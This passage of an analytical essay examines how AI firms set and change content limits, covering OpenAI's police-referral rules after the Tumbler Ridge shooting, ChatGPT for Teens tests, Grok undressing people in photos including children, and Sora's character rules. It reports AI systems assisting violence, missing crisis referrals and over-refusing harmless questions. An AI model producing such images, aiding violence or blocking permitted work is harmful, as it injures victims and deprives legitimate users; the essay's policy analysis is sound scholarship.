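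O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI executive, explained the decision not to tell the police in a letter to the Canadian government sixteen days later. Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. Van Rootselaar had also evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider the risk imminent. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

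Under the two-share model, OpenAI originally had weak reasons to report users to the police. The victims of an attack are mostly strangers to the company, and it argues in another case that it has no duty to warn them. Reporting a paying customer by mistake could lose it a subscription and frighten other customers away. These incentives would make a firm too slow to call the police, although a firm that sincerely valued its users' privacy might have set the same threshold.

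OpenAI now bears more of the cost of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Canadian ministers summoned its executives and threatened regulation. Thirty more plaintiffs have joined the legal action, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In September British Columbia also sued. The province says it has had to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and it wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, summarizing the Guardian's report). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

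### How the referral rule works now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews accounts. Classifiers and other software flag an account. Trained staff then read the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban.

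OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, roughly one for every five million of its billion weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside the company can tell from the total whether the new criteria produced more reports, or how many of the people reported were dangerous.

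Reports about child sexual exploitation are far more common than reports about threats of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* says the company sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Some of the difference must come from how often each problem occurs and how easily software can recognise a known image. But American law also requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, and imposes no equivalent general duty for threats of violence.

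Suppose a wrongful report does $20,000 of damage to the person reported, an attack does $100 million of damage, and a report gives the police a one in ten chance of preventing it. Missing an attacker then costs $10 million on average, so a planner might set the threshold for violence at 20,000 / 10,020,000, or about 0.2%. Among users right at that threshold, OpenAI would report about 500 harmless people for every real attacker.

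Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects to this kind of reasoning in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argues that if the standard for reporting is too low, people who have done nothing may face a police investigation "or worse". A duty to report would also encourage companies to monitor private conversations more closely, and a rule for chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, which together contain nearly everything people write.

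The calculation above leaves out most of this, because it counts only the damage to the person reported. If each wrongful report also did $1 million of damage by making other people afraid to discuss violent thoughts, including some who would have calmed down by talking, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to about 9%. Both damage figures are guesses, but the threshold depends heavily on a loss that is spread over millions of users and that no court will make OpenAI pay for.

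Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI told the FBI about conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. OpenAI cites the arrest as a success. The man was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies the accusation and complains that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the man was locked up for nearly two months by mistake, while OpenAI lost at most one customer.

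Geist proposes that governments start by requiring companies to publish their reporting standards and annual totals. Outsiders could then debate where the threshold should be before the next attack, though disclosure would not settle the question.

### Limits that ignore the reason for asking

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence. ChatGPT will tell all users less about past mass attacks and the attackers, including facts publicly available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct an attack, describe the attacker's weapons or how they obtained them, or compare in detail the harm different attacks did. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about the effects on victims and about warning signs.

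Historians, journalists and people who plan school security will lose useful answers if chatbots limit what they say about past attacks. The benefit is harder to estimate. Under the expected-cost rule, blocking information available in news archives prevents little harm. OpenAI might reply that a chatbot can combine scattered facts into something close to an attack plan, and can keep someone obsessed with past attacks talking about them for hours. These risks would justify limits on reconstructions more easily than limits on single facts.

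Ignoring the user's stated reason helps against attackers who falsely claim to be researchers, since ChatGPT can't check. But it also leaves harmless users with no way to get the answer. Anthropic addresses this problem in biology and computer security by verifying some professionals and giving them looser filters. A company would have less reason to do this for historians of violence, who are few and unlikely to sign large contracts.

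Under stricter rules for teenagers, ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. A 16-year-old who hunts with her parents or is building an alarm for a school project will get less help, as will any adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager.

OpenAI will also let ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and may pause the account if this keeps happening. The Raines had asked for conversations about self-harm methods to end automatically. One reason to treat the two differently is that cutting off a suicidal user may directly harm the person the limit should protect. But an angry user might also calm down if the conversation continues.

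### Tests of the teenage version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and published the results in October.

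The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version refused explicit sexual roleplay as promised. But ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the conversations where it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms. When testers using new accounts explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, parents received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

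The alerts seem to have used a threshold based on accumulated history. That would reduce false alarms about a teenager who makes one dark joke, but miss a child who opens an account during a crisis. A better rule might combine severity and history, so that one very serious message would be enough to trigger an alert.

The institute also registered test accounts as adults. OpenAI's system moved none to the teenage version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's stated policy of treating users as minors when their age is in doubt. The system may have given too much weight to the registered age, or the accounts may have had too little activity for a confident estimate. Later in October, OpenAI said it had strengthened the system to keep checking for new signals.

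OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). That could explain the missing alerts on new accounts, but it explains the missed crisis referrals less well, because those depend on what ChatGPT itself writes. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, which gives it some reason to avoid a harsh verdict.

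The institute measured only under-blocking, but its results and the rules on weapons together suggest that ChatGPT can be too strict and too lax with the same teenager. A simple filter can block questions about guns or alarms, along with many harmless ones, and a company can tighten it within weeks of a scandal. Recognising that a child is in danger may require following a long conversation in which no single message is alarming. To miss fewer of these children, the company would need a better classifier or would have to alert many more parents whose children are safe.

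### Grok's images and Sora's characters

Axios described Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most permissive of the large chatbots. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies, often beneath the victim's own post. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

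On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also meant xAI would earn money from any abuse that continued. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

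Few legitimate users lost anything important. Letting a shopper see herself in a swimsuit she might buy is worth very little compared with the harm of a sexual image of a child. Almost any estimate of the benefit and the harm supports a strict limit here, so a difficult trade-off can't explain why xAI didn't have one. A better explanation is that xAI bore little of the harm. The victims had not asked Grok for anything and could not punish xAI by cancelling, and the Take It Down Act's removal duty didn't take effect until May.

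OpenAI moved much faster when film studios objected. It released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users could make videos of well-known characters unless the copyright owner had opted out, and within days the app was full of such videos. On 3 October, Altman said rightsholders would get more control over the use of their characters, under a system closer to opt-in.

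Before this change, studios had to act to stop users from copying their characters. Now users need the studio's agreement first, even for a parody, although American law permits some parodies without permission. OpenAI had little reason to defend fans who wanted to make parodies, because they paid nothing or a flat fee for the app.

Blocking characters could also be profitable. Disney later agreed to license its characters to Sora for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No studio would make such a deal if users could already make the same videos without a licence. The deal collapsed before Disney paid, because OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026. But in October 2025 the prospect of such deals gave OpenAI another reason to please the studios.

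### Organised and scattered victims

The table compares how long it took each company to announce its first change.

| Limit | Who objected | Time to the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Film characters in Sora 2 | Studios and other rightsholders | 3 days after launch |
| OpenAI's police referrals | Canadian ministers | 16 days after the attack |
| Grok's sexualised images | Victims, then regulators | About 2 weeks |
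| Parental controls for ChatGPT | One family | About a month after the lawsuit, 5 months after the death |
| Minors' chats on Character.AI | Several families | About a year after the first lawsuit, 20 months after the death |

The order matches the two-share model's prediction. A studio knows which characters it owns, employs lawyers and can claim up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes in the United States, so a thousand works could mean $150 million in damages. A bereaved family has to find out what the chatbot wrote, hire a lawyer and then persuade a court that the law covers its loss. The firm therefore bears a much larger share of the harm from a copied cartoon character than from many injuries that do more damage.

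Organised users can also get a limit loosened quickly. Anthropic revealed its hidden restriction on AI research two days after developers complained. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, people who had become attached to it protested, nearly 6,000 signed a petition, and OpenAI brought the model back. The signers were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but they knew what they had lost and could find each other. Adults who found ChatGPT less useful during its restrictive period did not organise a comparable campaign.

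Five cases can't establish a general rule, and the times aren't strictly comparable. A company can promise within a day to block characters, but building parental controls that work takes longer. The times are also measured from different kinds of events. For Grok, the harm was public from the beginning, whereas Adam Raine's parents learned about his conversations only after he died. The companies also differ in size and in how much they fear each kind of publicity.

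### What the cases cannot prove

The cases that journalists and courts bring to light are nearly always ones in which a firm failed to prevent harm. A collection of scandals will therefore show firms becoming stricter even if they loosened many other limits unnoticed over the same period. It also provides little evidence about firms whose limits were just as weak but who were lucky.

A period without incidents after a change also doesn't show that the change worked. If a weak referral rule led to a mass attack once every ten years on average, most years would pass without one whether or not OpenAI changed the rule. To know whether the new criteria help, we would need to compare what happened to people OpenAI reported with what happened to similar people it didn't report.

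The order of events can also mislead. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with experts several months before the letter, so at least part of the change was probably under way before the shooting. The limits of 30 October came sixteen days after eight state attorneys general sued the company. According to Bernard and Hendrix, those suits allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence or failed to discourage it, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. OpenAI had been working on the problem of violence since at least February, and had other lawsuits and a shooting to respond to, so the timing alone does not show that these suits prompted the new limits.

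A firm may also change a limit because it has learned more about a risk. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's leaders could reasonably have believed that people who describe violent scenarios to a chatbot almost never act on them. The eight deaths there gave them reason to revise that belief even if they expected no lawsuit. But the information was not entirely new, because some OpenAI staff had reached the right conclusion eight months earlier.

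Learning is a less plausible explanation for two of the other changes. OpenAI knew that film characters belonged to studios before it released Sora 2, and Meta's staff had read and approved the passage about children. OpenAI changed its limit after the studios objected, and Meta changed its limit when Reuters was about to publish. These are the clearest examples here of a firm moving a limit because it was about to bear more of the consequences.

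OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. As Rijo observes, the company hasn't committed to publishing how many accounts it bans, how many conversations ChatGPT ends or how often its age estimates are wrong. If OpenAI published those figures, and someone followed up on some of the people it reports, outsiders could begin to count both the harmless and the dangerous users caught by each limit.
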